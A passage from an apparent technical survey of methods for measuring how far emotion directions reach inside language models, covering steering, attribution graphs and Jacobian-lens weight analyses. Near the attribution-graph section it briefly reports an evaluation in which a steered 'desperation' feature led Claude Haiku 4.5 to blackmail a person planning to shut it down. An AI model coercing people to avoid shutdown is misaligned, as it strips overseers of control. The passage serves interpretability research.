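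Counterweights and backups affect measured breadth differently. A counterweight should respond to both steering and ablation, so it would add to the number of responding components while reducing the effect on the output. A backup that becomes active only after damage might not respond to steering at all, and would appear only when the experimenter ablates the direction. Steering in small steps, both toward and away from the emotion, would help to tell them apart, because a counterweight's response should grow in proportion to the steering strength.

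Normalisation complicates the count for every component because changing one part of the stream rescales the rest. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removed a set of heads from GPT-2 small while holding the scale of every normalisation step fixed at its ordinary value. The known backup heads kept 81% of their increase in importance, so rescaling had not created most of it. The other heads' average change fell from about zero to −0.030, which means rescaling had been hiding a small decline in them. The score for distinguishing backup heads from other heads rose from 0.941 to 0.983 out of 1. Freezing the scale is also a sensible extra step when counting the components that respond to an emotion direction.

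The count can also mislead because models often barely respond to a small intervention. *Characterizing stable regions* found regions of activation space within which changes hardly affect the output, with boundaries that become sharper as training proceeds and models grow. A count at one strength could therefore be low because the intervention stays inside such a region, and a slightly stronger intervention might affect far more components.

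Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured how far they had to rotate the residual stream at layer 2 before the second-to-last layer changed substantially. In six models, concept directions required less rotation than even mixtures of two such directions, while random directions showed no such difference. They expressed this with an exponent, p, which is 2 if the model treats all mixtures alike and was about 2.3 for concept directions. If two directions are equally potent, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture requires about 5% more rotation than either one alone, so the preference for concept directions, though consistent, was small.

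One group of researchers first tried using a single threshold for all directions, set from random directions, but abandoned it because the most responsive directions were about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive on one measure. An experimenter counting responders should therefore plot the count against steering strength for both the emotion direction and the controls. Otherwise, a large difference in counts might show only that one direction had just crossed a boundary that the others were about to cross.

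Responses can also fade with depth. *Transformer Dynamics* (2025) reports that activations displaced in the middle layers tended to return toward their usual path, more reliably than those displaced at the start or near the end. Two directions could therefore have the same number of responders, with one direction's confined to the next few layers and the other's spread throughout the rest of the model, so the count should be broken down by layer.

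### Where emotion directions act in the network

Studies of emotion circuits have mostly looked for the components that produce an emotion representation, not those that respond to it. In the most detailed study, *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to reply to everyday events in one of six emotions and computed a direction for each emotion at every layer. They then ranked neurons by how strongly each one wrote along the emotion direction, and attention heads by how much ablating each one reduced activity along that direction.

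Ablating the top two to four neurons in each layer greatly reduced activity along the direction, and extending this to 128 neurons per layer added little. Ablating a handful of heads per layer had a similar effect, while ablating randomly chosen neurons or heads had almost none. This shows that a few components write most of the activity along the direction, but any number of components could still read it.

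Wang and colleagues then combined neurons and heads into a circuit for each emotion. They fixed the circuit's size in advance at ten components per attention or MLP block, so the size is not a finding. Circuits for different emotions shared few neurons (an average overlap of 0.056) but many more heads (0.454). *Interpreting and Enhancing Emotional Circuits in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found a related pattern in models that also process images, where earlier heads specialised in particular groups of emotions and later heads served all of them. If the components that respond to an emotion direction are organised in the same way, steering toward "afraid" and "angry" would change many of the same heads but mostly different neurons, and a count for one emotion would include components that serve every emotion.

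Wang and colleagues measured each block's effect to decide how many components each circuit should get from it. They pushed one block's output at a time along its emotion direction and measured how far the model's final state moved toward that emotion. They call this the block's direct causal effect, but it is a total effect by the definition used above because they let all later layers recompute. It does not measure how many components carried the effect.

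*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) examines the depth at which models process emotion. The researchers had ten models read people's descriptions of events and choose the emotion from 13 options, then analysed at least 2,700 descriptions that the models had labelled correctly. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, a simple classifier identified the emotion from the stream about as accurately at layer 10 as at any later layer.

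They then copied activations from a run on one description into a run on another, at the last token and five layers at a time. The emotion label transferred when they copied attention outputs around layers 9 to 11, or MLP outputs at slightly later layers. Attention at the last token also began to focus on emotionally important words at layer 9. The larger models showed the same concentration in the middle layers. A task with similar syntax but no emotion depended mainly on the final layers, so the middle layers were not equally important for every task.

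Tak and colleagues also steered along appraisals, which are judgements such as how pleasant a situation is or whether someone else caused it. At layer 9, steering toward pleasantness produced more joy and pride, and steering toward someone else being responsible produced more anger. Steering at earlier layers gave results that made no psychological sense, and at later layers it had no effect. They think the middle layers overwrite earlier changes, and that the appraisal and emotion directions have become unrelated by the late layers.

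This resembles the finding from Sofroniew and colleagues that steering Claude along "blissful" or "hostile" strongly shifts its preferences only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention heads there may detect the emotion at the tokens describing each activity and attend to the more pleasant option. If so, steering in later layers can't affect those heads. But both results come from a single task with a one-word or one-letter answer. Tone or the decision to cheat might depend on emotion in other layers, so a count from one steered layer could miss much of an emotion's influence.

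Keeman (2026), in *Whether, Not Which*, found that models detect emotional significance earlier than they identify the emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote 96 short scenes with no emotion words, such as a kitchen table set for two with one plate untouched and the coffee cold. In six models, classifiers perfectly separated these scenes from neutral ones, starting in early layers. Telling eight emotions apart was slightly harder and depended more on middle and late layers. Copying activations from a text with emotion words into one of these scenes helped the model name the scene's own emotion, even when the other text expressed a different emotion. The copied activations apparently conveyed that something emotional was happening, but not which emotion.

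Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average across emotions to get their "desperate" direction, so a count of the components that respond to it would largely leave out those that respond to emotional text of any kind.

It also matters whether an emotion keeps the same direction from layer to layer. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the pattern of similarities among emotions at 14 layers and found it fairly stable from the early-middle layers on. But this does not show that "desperate" keeps the same direction throughout, because the pattern would stay the same if all the directions rotated together. Wang and colleagues compared the directions themselves and found cosine similarities typically above 0.90 in the later layers.

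van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, obtained less stable results in two other open models. They looked for an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions at each layer. In Gemma-4-E4B, the main axis of variation among emotions matched human ratings of pleasantness best at layers 13 to 16 of 42. With one set of stories the match then fell almost to zero by layer 18, although the overall arrangement of emotions hardly changed. In Apertus-8B the match was close to zero until about halfway through the model, then rose sharply. In neither model did the pleasantness axis keep a consistent direction across depth. Some of this may be noise, since van der Ben and colleagues used nine stories per emotion where Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200.

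If the direction rotates between layers, removing the original "desperate" direction at a later layer would leave the emotion represented along its new direction. The removal test should therefore also restore activity along the "desperate" direction computed at that later layer to its level without the intervention. If an effect remains after both removals, something other than the emotion concept, such as a plan, is probably carrying it by then.

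### How far the influence travels across tokens

According to Sofroniew and colleagues, a language model's early layers carry the literal emotional content of the words, and later layers carry the emotion relevant in context. When a user says they are not feeling an emotion, early layers still show activity along that emotion's direction at the emotion word, but the activity falls almost to zero by the late layers. When a text describes one person as calm and another as afraid and later refers to "her", the emotion of the person she refers to reappears only in the later layers. Steering in early layers might therefore change how the model reads a word, while steering in late layers might change how it uses the meaning of the whole passage.

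Sofroniew and colleagues also tested how well activity before a reply predicts activity in the reply. They used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one they expected in the response, such as a user who is relaxed about recurring chest pains. Activity at the colon just before Claude's reply correlated strongly with average activity over the first 20 tokens of the reply (r = 0.87). Activity at the end of the user's message was a weaker predictor (r = 0.59). Activity at the colon therefore seems to reflect an emotion prepared for the reply, not just the user's emotion. But the correlation doesn't show that activity at the colon causes the later activity, because the reply can also draw on the user's message directly. Steering at the colon alone and measuring the components at each reply token would test this.

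Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting representation of a character's emotion, present even when the character doesn't express it. They trained a classifier on dialogues covering 15 emotions. It identified the emotion 76% of the time when the character was hiding it and 39% of the time when the character was discussing a neutral topic, compared with about 7% for guessing. But it responded only weakly to ordinary documents, and the passages that activated it most had little emotional content. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A lasting representation could still exist in a nonlinear form, or in the keys and values of earlier tokens.

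*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found lasting traces of the user's emotion. The researchers had Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B write replies of up to 512 tokens and trained a classifier to recover the user's emotion from the activations at any point in the reply. Its accuracy declined across 400 tokens, and joy and surprise faded much faster than negative emotions generally did. This result is compatible with Claude having no persistent state. A reply to a grieving user stays sympathetic, so a classifier could infer the grief from the reply's wording even if the model kept no separate record of it.

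Steering can also affect later tokens by two routes, through attention to the altered activations and through the text the model writes. If an experimenter steers toward "afraid" during the user's message and the model starts its reply with a warning, every later token can respond to the warning. The experimenter can separate the two routes by feeding the model the same reply with and without steering on the user's message. Any difference at the reply tokens must then come through attention to the altered activations. Any further differences when the model writes freely come from the words it has already chosen.

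## Reach in attribution graphs

A steering experiment can show that thousands of components respond to an emotion direction, but tracing the route to each one takes further experiments. An attribution graph shows the routes for one prompt as a diagram of internal features and the links between them. The reach of an emotion feature is how much of the graph it influences.

### How researchers build the graph

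In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues built their graphs from features rather than neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLP blocks using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token.

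Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. Even the best one for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore added an error term at each MLP block, equal to whatever the features had missed, and held the attention weights and normalisation scales at their values from the original run. The corrected version reproduces the original output for that prompt exactly.

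Holding these quantities fixed also makes the links between features linear. If a source s has activity aₛ, and each unit of that activity adds wₛₜ to the input of a target t, then

link from s to t = aₛ · wₛₜ

input to t = sum of all links into t

The number wₛₜ covers every route that doesn't pass through another feature, whether directly along the residual stream or through the V and O matrices of attention heads. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the error terms. Error nodes have outgoing links but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

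Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for about 80% of that influence. They then prune the remaining links in a similar way. Together, the two steps typically leave a tenth of the nodes and one link in 500.

### Links, thresholds and paths

The simplest measure of reach is the number of direct links leaving the emotion feature, but this count misses features that it influences only through other features. To include indirect influence, Ameisen and colleagues divide each link's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values of all links into the same target, which gives the link's share of the target's input. Multiplying the shares along a path gives the path's strength, and adding the strengths of all paths from one node to another gives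 the first node's influence on the second.

If M is the matrix of shares, M² contains the sums over all two-link paths, M³ the sums over all three-link paths, and so on. The total influence is

M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. Links never run backwards, so the series ends at the longest path in the graph. Multiplying I + M + M² + … by I − M then cancels everything except I, which gives the formula.

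Suppose a "desperate" feature E supplies 0.6 of the input to feature A ("options are running out") and 0.2 of the input to feature B ("urgent wording"). A supplies 0.5 of the input to feature C ("take a shortcut"). The output receives 0.5 of its input from C and 0.4 from B. All the remaining inputs come from other nodes.

| Node | Paths from E | Influence of E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.2 |
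| C | 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Output | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.15 + 0.08 | 0.23 |

E has two direct links. It reaches two nodes at an influence threshold of 0.25 and four at 0.1. The effective number of responders, which needs no threshold and can also be computed from the last column, is 1.33² / 0.543, or about 3.3 nodes.

E's influence on the output, 0.23, measures strength more than breadth, since a single path could produce the same number. It is also calculated without signs, so if E raised the output's score along one path and lowered it equally along another, the influence would still be positive even though the net effect would be zero. And because each link is a share of a feature's input, supplying 0.6 of the input to a barely active feature counts as much as supplying 0.6 to a very active one.

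Pruning can greatly change reach. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues kept 236 nodes with a pruning threshold of 0.95 but only 27 at 0.7. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead traces links for at most the 7,500 most influential features, partly to save memory. *ADAG* (2026), which builds graphs from a model's own neurons, keeps those whose contribution to the output exceeds a chosen fraction of the total.

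All of these methods rank features by their importance for the next token, which is a poor criterion for measuring breadth. A "desperate" feature might influence a plan that affects the text three sentences later but not the next token, and pruning would remove that plan from the graph. The experimenter should therefore calculate the emotion feature's influence in the unpruned graph before applying a threshold.

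The number of features reached also depends on the kind of transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues report that paths from the prompt to the output average 3.7 links with per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes to a single layer, and 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph reduced to features in the first layer. A chain of "desperate" features, each activating the next, would inflate reach in the same way, even though their content had not reached any new process.

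Grouping features with the same meaning before counting them would reduce this problem. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the grouping but does not account for where each feature occurs or how features influence each other. Counts of direct links are also hard to compare across methods. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), for example, a link between two features includes effects that pass through the original model's MLP blocks, which other graphs would show as separate steps.

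### Finding the emotion in the graph

The emotion directions from Sofroniew and colleagues are averages over stories, so they don't necessarily correspond to nodes in a graph. One way to find corresponding features is to compare the emotion direction with the vectors that features write to the residual stream. The vectors that features read are less useful, because a feature that reads "desperate" and writes "take a shortcut" responds to the emotion without representing it. The experimenter can then check that the chosen features are active in desperate passages and that ablating them reduces activity along the direction.

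Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026), in *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, instead chose features by their effects. They had seven models read people's descriptions of events and name one of six emotions, and looked for SAE features that were strongly active for each emotion at the last token. They measured how much ablating each candidate changed the score of the emotion's name, discarded features that affected all six names about equally, and kept the smallest set that produced most of the effect. This left an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion.

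Fear relied on the fewest features, each with a strong effect, while disgust relied on more features with weaker effects. Comparing one fear feature with one disgust feature would therefore understate the reach of disgust. The selection procedure also favours features that help the model name an emotion. It could miss features through which fear makes a model more cautious, because they may not affect the word "fear" at all.

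An alternative is to make the emotion direction itself a node. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, and h is the residual stream at some layer and position, the node's activity is h · v. The strength of its link to a later feature is that activity times the amount one unit of v adds to the feature's input. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) suggests that an analysis of downstream connections should extend to any component that a vector in the residual stream can describe. Adding the node risks counting the same influence twice, because earlier features produce the activity along v and their links to later features already include its effect. The experimenter has to subtract the part that passes through v from those links so that each feature's inputs still add up to the correct total.

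Using a single feature can also fail because transcoders often split one concept among many features. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. A model could likewise have separate features for a desperate debtor and a desperate programmer. Each would have a narrow reach even if desperation in general had a wide one. The experimenter should therefore combine the reach of all the emotion features active on each prompt.

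### Many prompts and matched features

An attribution graph describes how a model arrives at one token after one prompt. A feature might influence a great deal while the model writes code and very little while it translates a recipe, so researchers need to average reach over prompts with different subjects and tasks. The average doesn't show whether a direction reaches the same features each time. If "desperate" reaches 50 features on each of 100 prompts, the total number of different features could be anywhere from 50, if they are always the same, to 5,000, if they change with every prompt. A high total would fit much better with the idea of broadcast, so researchers should report it along with the average per prompt.

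Tracing attribution graphs takes a manageable amount of time for small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that each graph took seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one. At two minutes each, 1,000 graphs would take about 33 hours.

As with steering, the average should be compared with the average for other concepts, such as hunger. A link's weight is proportional to its source's activity, so a very active feature tends to have more links above any threshold, whatever it represents. The control features should therefore write vectors of about the same length to the residual stream as the emotion features do. They should also be active at similar layers and positions, because a feature in an earlier layer or at an earlier token has more nodes it can influence.

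### Fixed attention and the routes it hides

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they don't show how an emotion could change what the model attends to, which is one of the main ways it could redirect processing. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph has a strong link from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question, the graph links the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but doesn't show how the model identified B as correct.

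An emotion could easily affect an answer by changing where attention heads attend. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest, for example, that attention heads attend to the more pleasant of two activities. If so, a graph that holds attention fixed would include the information copied from the chosen activity but not the emotion's role in choosing it. The measured reach could be close to zero even though the emotion had determined the answer.

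Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to trace how attention patterns form. If features fₘ make up the stream at the current position and features gₙ make up the stream at a position that a head might attend to, then, leaving aside rescaling and errors,

match score = Σₘ Σₙ (Q fₘ) · (K gₙ)

Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each attention head contributes to each link, to find the heads that matter and then explain where those heads attend.

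Kamath and colleagues used the method on the question "The color of a banana is yellow?", which Claude 3.5 Haiku answers with "Yes". It answers "No" if the question says "red". Later features receive strong input from the word "banana" in both cases, but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour is correct, and another group does when it is wrong. The researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only where these heads compute their match scores, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". A graph with fixed attention would largely leave out this effect of the colour.

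The same method could reveal a "blissful" feature at one option matching a "which would you prefer?" feature at the point where the model answers. Including such effects in reach is harder than adding up paths, because each term in the attention score belongs to a pair of features. One solution is to remove every term that involves the emotion, recompute the attention weights with softmax and measure how much the inputs to later features change. This includes the competition between positions for attention, which Kamath and colleagues cannot yet identify automatically. But if the match requires both the emotion and the other feature, each would get credit for the whole effect, so their reaches shouldn't be added together.

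In the more detailed graphs, Kamath and colleagues linked only features in adjacent layers, because the number of possible chains of attention heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. They used SAEs trained on the residual stream, which means the links through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study. An emotion that persists through 20 layers can also appear as 20 separate nodes, so grouping nodes is even more important.

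Other researchers have tried to make attention easier to trace. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes the OpenMOSS team's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, which include attention features as separate nodes. For each of these nodes, the interface lists the pairs of features that contributed most to where it attends. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes training GPT-2 further so that most attention connections have no effect. In the resulting model, accounting for 90% of the attention behind a link took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. But the extra training changes the model, so an emotion might not have the same reach in the sparse version as in the original.

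### What the features miss

Error nodes have no incoming links, so the graph leaves out any influence the emotion has through computation that the features failed to capture. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 with their 10-million-feature cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. On one prompt, which disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

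In the worked example, E's influence on the output was 0.23, and 0.1 of the output's input came from nodes outside the example. If that 0.1 came from an error node that depended entirely on E, E's true influence would be 0.33. An experimenter can test for influence through error nodes by steering the original model, recomputing the error terms and checking whether they change in a way that affects later features. The features may also fail to capture part of the emotion direction, in which case the graph would understate its reach.

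By default, attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, so a feature that is fully suppressed disappears along with the link that suppressed it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when the model recognises a name. Omitting suppressed features matters for emotion because, according to Cosmides and Tooby, one of an emotion's main functions is to turn off other mental programs. Comparing a calm prompt with a desperate one, and including every feature active on either, would recover some of these links.

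The replacement model may respond to changes differently from the original, even where its features capture the original activations well. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features across 20 prompts and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that influence in the graph tracks real effects. However, they kept attention fixed during the ablations and confined each ablation to a few layers. In other tests, changes in the two models pointed in similar directions after one layer (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew over further layers, so estimates of long-range reach are the least reliable.

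*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that transcoders reproduced the outputs of MLP blocks reasonably well. But replacing those blocks with transcoders in the running model changed its predictions substantially more than using sparse versions of its own neurons did. An emotion's reach is worth measuring in graphs built with each method, because a wide reach that appears only with transcoders could come from the transcoders' features rather than from the model.

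### Published graphs involving emotion

No published attribution graph appears to measure the reach of an emotion feature. Ameisen and colleagues published a graph for a short text about a girl who used to hate school but now likes it, which the model completes with "happy". That graph traces what leads to an emotion word, whereas reach concerns what an emotion later influences. The emotion circuits from Wang and colleagues also consist of components that produce an emotional reply, and Shu and colleagues measured how their features affect the names of six emotions. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) mentions that researchers can build attribution graphs from features for emotions such as distress, but doesn't report how far those features reach.

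The closest result is in the May 2026 update, in which Anthropic examined several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers listed the later features that each one connects to most strongly, using weights averaged over many texts instead of a graph for one prompt. They then steered with each feature in a test where an AI assistant could use evidence of an affair to blackmail the person about to shut it down. Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the test and refuses. Only one of the features made it resort to blackmail, and only that feature's connections suggested experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features for discussing desperation. The researchers didn't compare how many connections each feature had, so a feature for discussing desperation could reach as widely as the one that led to blackmail.

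## What the weights show about which directions are widely read

A model's weights are the same on every prompt, so comparing a direction with them shows how many later components would read it whenever it is active, while an attribution graph shows its reach on only one prompt. The comparison with the weights measures only reception, the weakest of the four senses of influence.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of this kind, on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested directions for words, SAE features and the output weights of neurons, but not emotion directions.

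### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

To find directions for words, the researchers asked how a small change to the residual stream affects what the model says. Let h_ℓ,t be the stream at layer ℓ and position t, and let h_final,t′ be the stream at the end of the model, at the same position or a later one. The Jacobian ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t is a matrix that gives the change in each entry of the final stream per unit of change in each entry of the earlier one, for very small changes. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is an average of these matrices:

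J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation h, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own output step:

token scores = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the output matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the stream at layer ℓ, called the J-lens vector for that token. Adding the vector for "lightning" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "lightning" now or later. (For Sonnet 4.5 the researchers stopped at the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made the results noisier.)

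Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* why it helps to include later positions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" whether or not the text will need his sport. That word is unlikely to come next but could easily come up later, so a method that considered only the next word would tend to miss it.

There are more J-lens vectors than dimensions in the stream, so some combination of them can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore combine only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space is the set of activations that can be written this way. An activation's J-space component is the nearest point in that set. These components account for at most about 10% of the variance in the model's activations.

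The researchers also measured how far other directions, such as SAE features, lie in the J-space. They put each direction through the lens and used excess kurtosis to check whether the resulting token scores had a sharp peak. For example, a feature for numerical limits had a kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens were forms of "limit" in several languages. A feature for the loop variable in a certain kind of program had a kurtosis of 0.3, and its top tokens were unrelated to loops. High kurtosis isn't enough to show that a feature represents an abstract concept, since features that simply make the model output a particular word next also have it.

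### How strongly the next MLP block amplifies a direction

The simplest of the broadcast measures is MLP gain. The researchers took a direction v of length one at some layer, fed it to the next layer's MLP block, and compared the length of the output with the typical length for random directions:

gain(v) = ‖MLP(v)‖ / median of ‖MLP(random direction)‖

They did this for 2,000 directions of each kind. In roughly the first third of the model, J-lens vectors had a gain of about 1, so the MLP blocks responded to them about as strongly as to random directions. The gain rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For comparison, they also measured the directions that individual neurons in the preceding layer write along. The model certainly uses those directions, but their gain stayed near 1 at every depth.

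They also sorted SAE features by kurtosis and sampled 2,000 from each of six bands, ranging from the top 1% to the bottom half. Features in the top band had the highest gain, and those in the bottom half had a gain near 1. Most of the directions an SAE finds therefore get no special amplification.

Gurnee and colleagues call the gain a first-pass approximation. A neuron's response depends on everything else in the stream, but here the block receives only the direction. The gain also measures how strongly the block responds, not how many of its neurons respond, since one very responsive neuron could produce the same gain of 10 as a thousand mildly responsive ones.

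### Matching neurons and heads to directions

To measure breadth more directly, the researchers compared each neuron's input weights with all 12,000 SAE features in the six bands to find its best match. If the matches were spread evenly, each band would account for about 17% of neurons. In the early part of the middle layers, the top band accounted for up to 42% and the bottom half for 6%, with the other bands in order between them. The neurons' output weights showed the same ordering, most strongly in later layers. In a separate comparison with J-lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions, the share of neurons that best matched a J-lens vector rose from about 15% in the early layers to 60–65% in the middle ones.

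The 42% is the total for a group of 2,000 features. In a layer with 10,000 neurons, that is 4,200 neurons, or about two per feature, compared with 0.3 per feature in the bottom half. Each neuron also counts only towards its best match, so a feature that came second for every neuron would score zero. The result shows that neurons tend to read features in the J-space, but not that thousands of neurons read any one feature.

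Tail energy is calculated for one direction at a time. With thousands of neurons, even a meaningless direction will resemble some of their weights by chance. The researchers therefore set a threshold τ that only one in 1,000 comparisons with a random direction exceeds, and added up the squared cosine similarities above it:

tail energy(v) = Σ cos²(wᵢ, v) over neurons i with |cos(wᵢ, v)| > τ

They divided this sum by the same sum for random directions. The ratio was well above 1 for J-lens vectors in the middle layers, about 1 for neuron directions, and higher for SAE features with higher kurtosis. The sum mixes strength with breadth, but counting the neurons above the threshold would measure breadth alone. For a typical random direction in a layer with 10,000 neurons, that count is about 10.

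For attention, the researchers computed a composition score by multiplying a direction by each head's query, key or value matrix in the next layer and taking the variance of the resulting vectors' lengths across heads. They did the same with the output matrices of the previous layer, and scaled every score so that random directions average 1. Directions in the J-space scored far above other directions on the value and output matrices, which determine what information heads move, but only somewhat above 1 on the query and key matrices, which determine where heads attend.

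But a high variance means that some heads read the direction much more strongly than others. Suppose a layer has ten heads and the ten lengths add up to 10:

| Lengths for the ten heads | Heads that read the direction | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every head | 10 | 0 |
| 2 for five heads, 0 for the rest | 5 | 1 |
| 10 for one head, 0 for the rest | 1 | 9 |

The narrowest pattern gets the highest composition score. The score is good evidence that some heads specialise in carrying J-space content, but on its own it does not show how many do.

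All these measures compare a direction only with the layer just before or after it. A direction that is widely read in the next layer might not be read at all ten layers later, so measuring breadth fully would require repeating the comparison for every later layer.

### Heads that copy words to later positions

An average over positions could also hide a narrow effect. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a change at each position affects the final layer at that position and each later one. A small share of the position pairs accounted for most of the effect. Many of these pairs were the same position or two positions close together, and others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones. Building the lens from only the most influential 10% to 20% of positions made it better at revealing the concepts a model was working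 with. Most of a strong J-lens vector's average effect might therefore fall on the next few tokens.

Only attention can carry a direction from one position to another. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors this way, scoring every head in the middle layers on two properties. W_OV is the product of a head's output and value matrices.

1. *Gain* is the average length of W_OV v over all the J-lens vectors, divided by the average for random directions.
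2. *Label preservation* measures whether the head copies each vector faithfully. For a word such as "lightning", the researchers checked how high "lightning" ranked among all the words whose own vector, after passing through the head, might resemble the result.

For the second score, they calculated cos(W_OV vᵢ, vⱼ) between each vector vᵢ and every vⱼ in the set, and found the rank of vᵢ itself. The score is the reciprocal of that rank, so a rank of 4 scores 1/4. They averaged these scores and compared the average with the result for random directions, so that a head that copies everything gets no credit.

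The researchers ranked the heads on both properties, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and called the best 1% broadcast heads. They then repeated the search with other sets of directions, including three groups of SAE features and the output weights of neurons. As another control, they applied a single random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which preserved their lengths and the angles between them. The broadcast heads for the original J-lens vectors scored clearly higher on both properties than the best heads for any other set.

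The researchers deleted these heads' outputs at every position to find out what the heads do. For comparison, they did the same with five sets of randomly chosen heads, each with the same number of heads from the same layers.

| Measurement | Broadcast heads deleted | Random heads deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 J-lens tokens that stay in the top 25, in the most affected layers | 0.67 | 0.86 |
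| Positions where the model's preferred next token changes | 5% | 2% |
| Rate of reporting an injected concept (0.54 with all heads intact) | 0.09 | No lower than with all heads intact |

The last row comes from the experiment with planted thoughts such as "lightning". The concept has to travel from the user's message to the reply, and a few heads seem to carry most of it. Deleting those heads also made the model's descriptions of experience less vivid, by about a third as much as removing the strongest J-lens directions did.

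The researchers chose the broadcast heads partly for their high gain. The random control heads matched them in number and layer but not in how much they write to the stream, so some of the difference could come from deleting more active heads. Heads with equally large outputs but poor label preservation would make a better control. Still, the small change in next-token choice suggests that deleting the broadcast heads causes little general damage.

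### Does the lens guarantee these results?

The researchers chose J-lens vectors for their average effect on the output, so the vectors' large effects may be unsurprising. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article, notes that a link with the model's verbal reports is expected given how the lens works. A short calculation shows that the same objection applies to the weights.

Leave aside attention and rescaling, and let K be the Jacobian of everything after the next MLP block. The block's input weights are W_in, its output weights are W_out, and D is a diagonal matrix of the neurons' current slopes, meaning how much each neuron's activity changes per unit of input. The Jacobian from before the block to the end of the model is then

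K (I + W_out D W_in)

If u is a token's row of W_U, the J-lens vector for that token is the average of

u K + Σᵢ cᵢ wᵢ

where wᵢ is neuron i's input weights and cᵢ is the neuron's slope times the effect of its output on the token's score. Every J-lens vector therefore contains a weighted sum of the input weights of the very neurons that the researchers went on to test. Some overlap between J-lens vectors and those neurons is guaranteed, and this overlap raises both tail energy and MLP gain. The value matrices of attention heads enter the formula in the same way. What the calculation can't tell us is how much of the tenfold gain this explains.

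The Jacobian from layer ℓ onwards doesn't contain the output weights of earlier layers, yet neurons and heads in the preceding layer also write along J-lens vectors far more than chance would predict. This is the best evidence in the paper that the results aren't just a product of the method. The alignment may arise simply because training changes a component's output weights in whatever direction improves the model's predictions. Nanda suggests in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* that many components need to use the same direction for a concept, and that they naturally converge on the one linked to the output word because the others tend to cancel out over many training steps. If so, the alignment is real, but it follows from how models learn to predict words.

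Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions the lens favours. For a direction v of length one, they showed that

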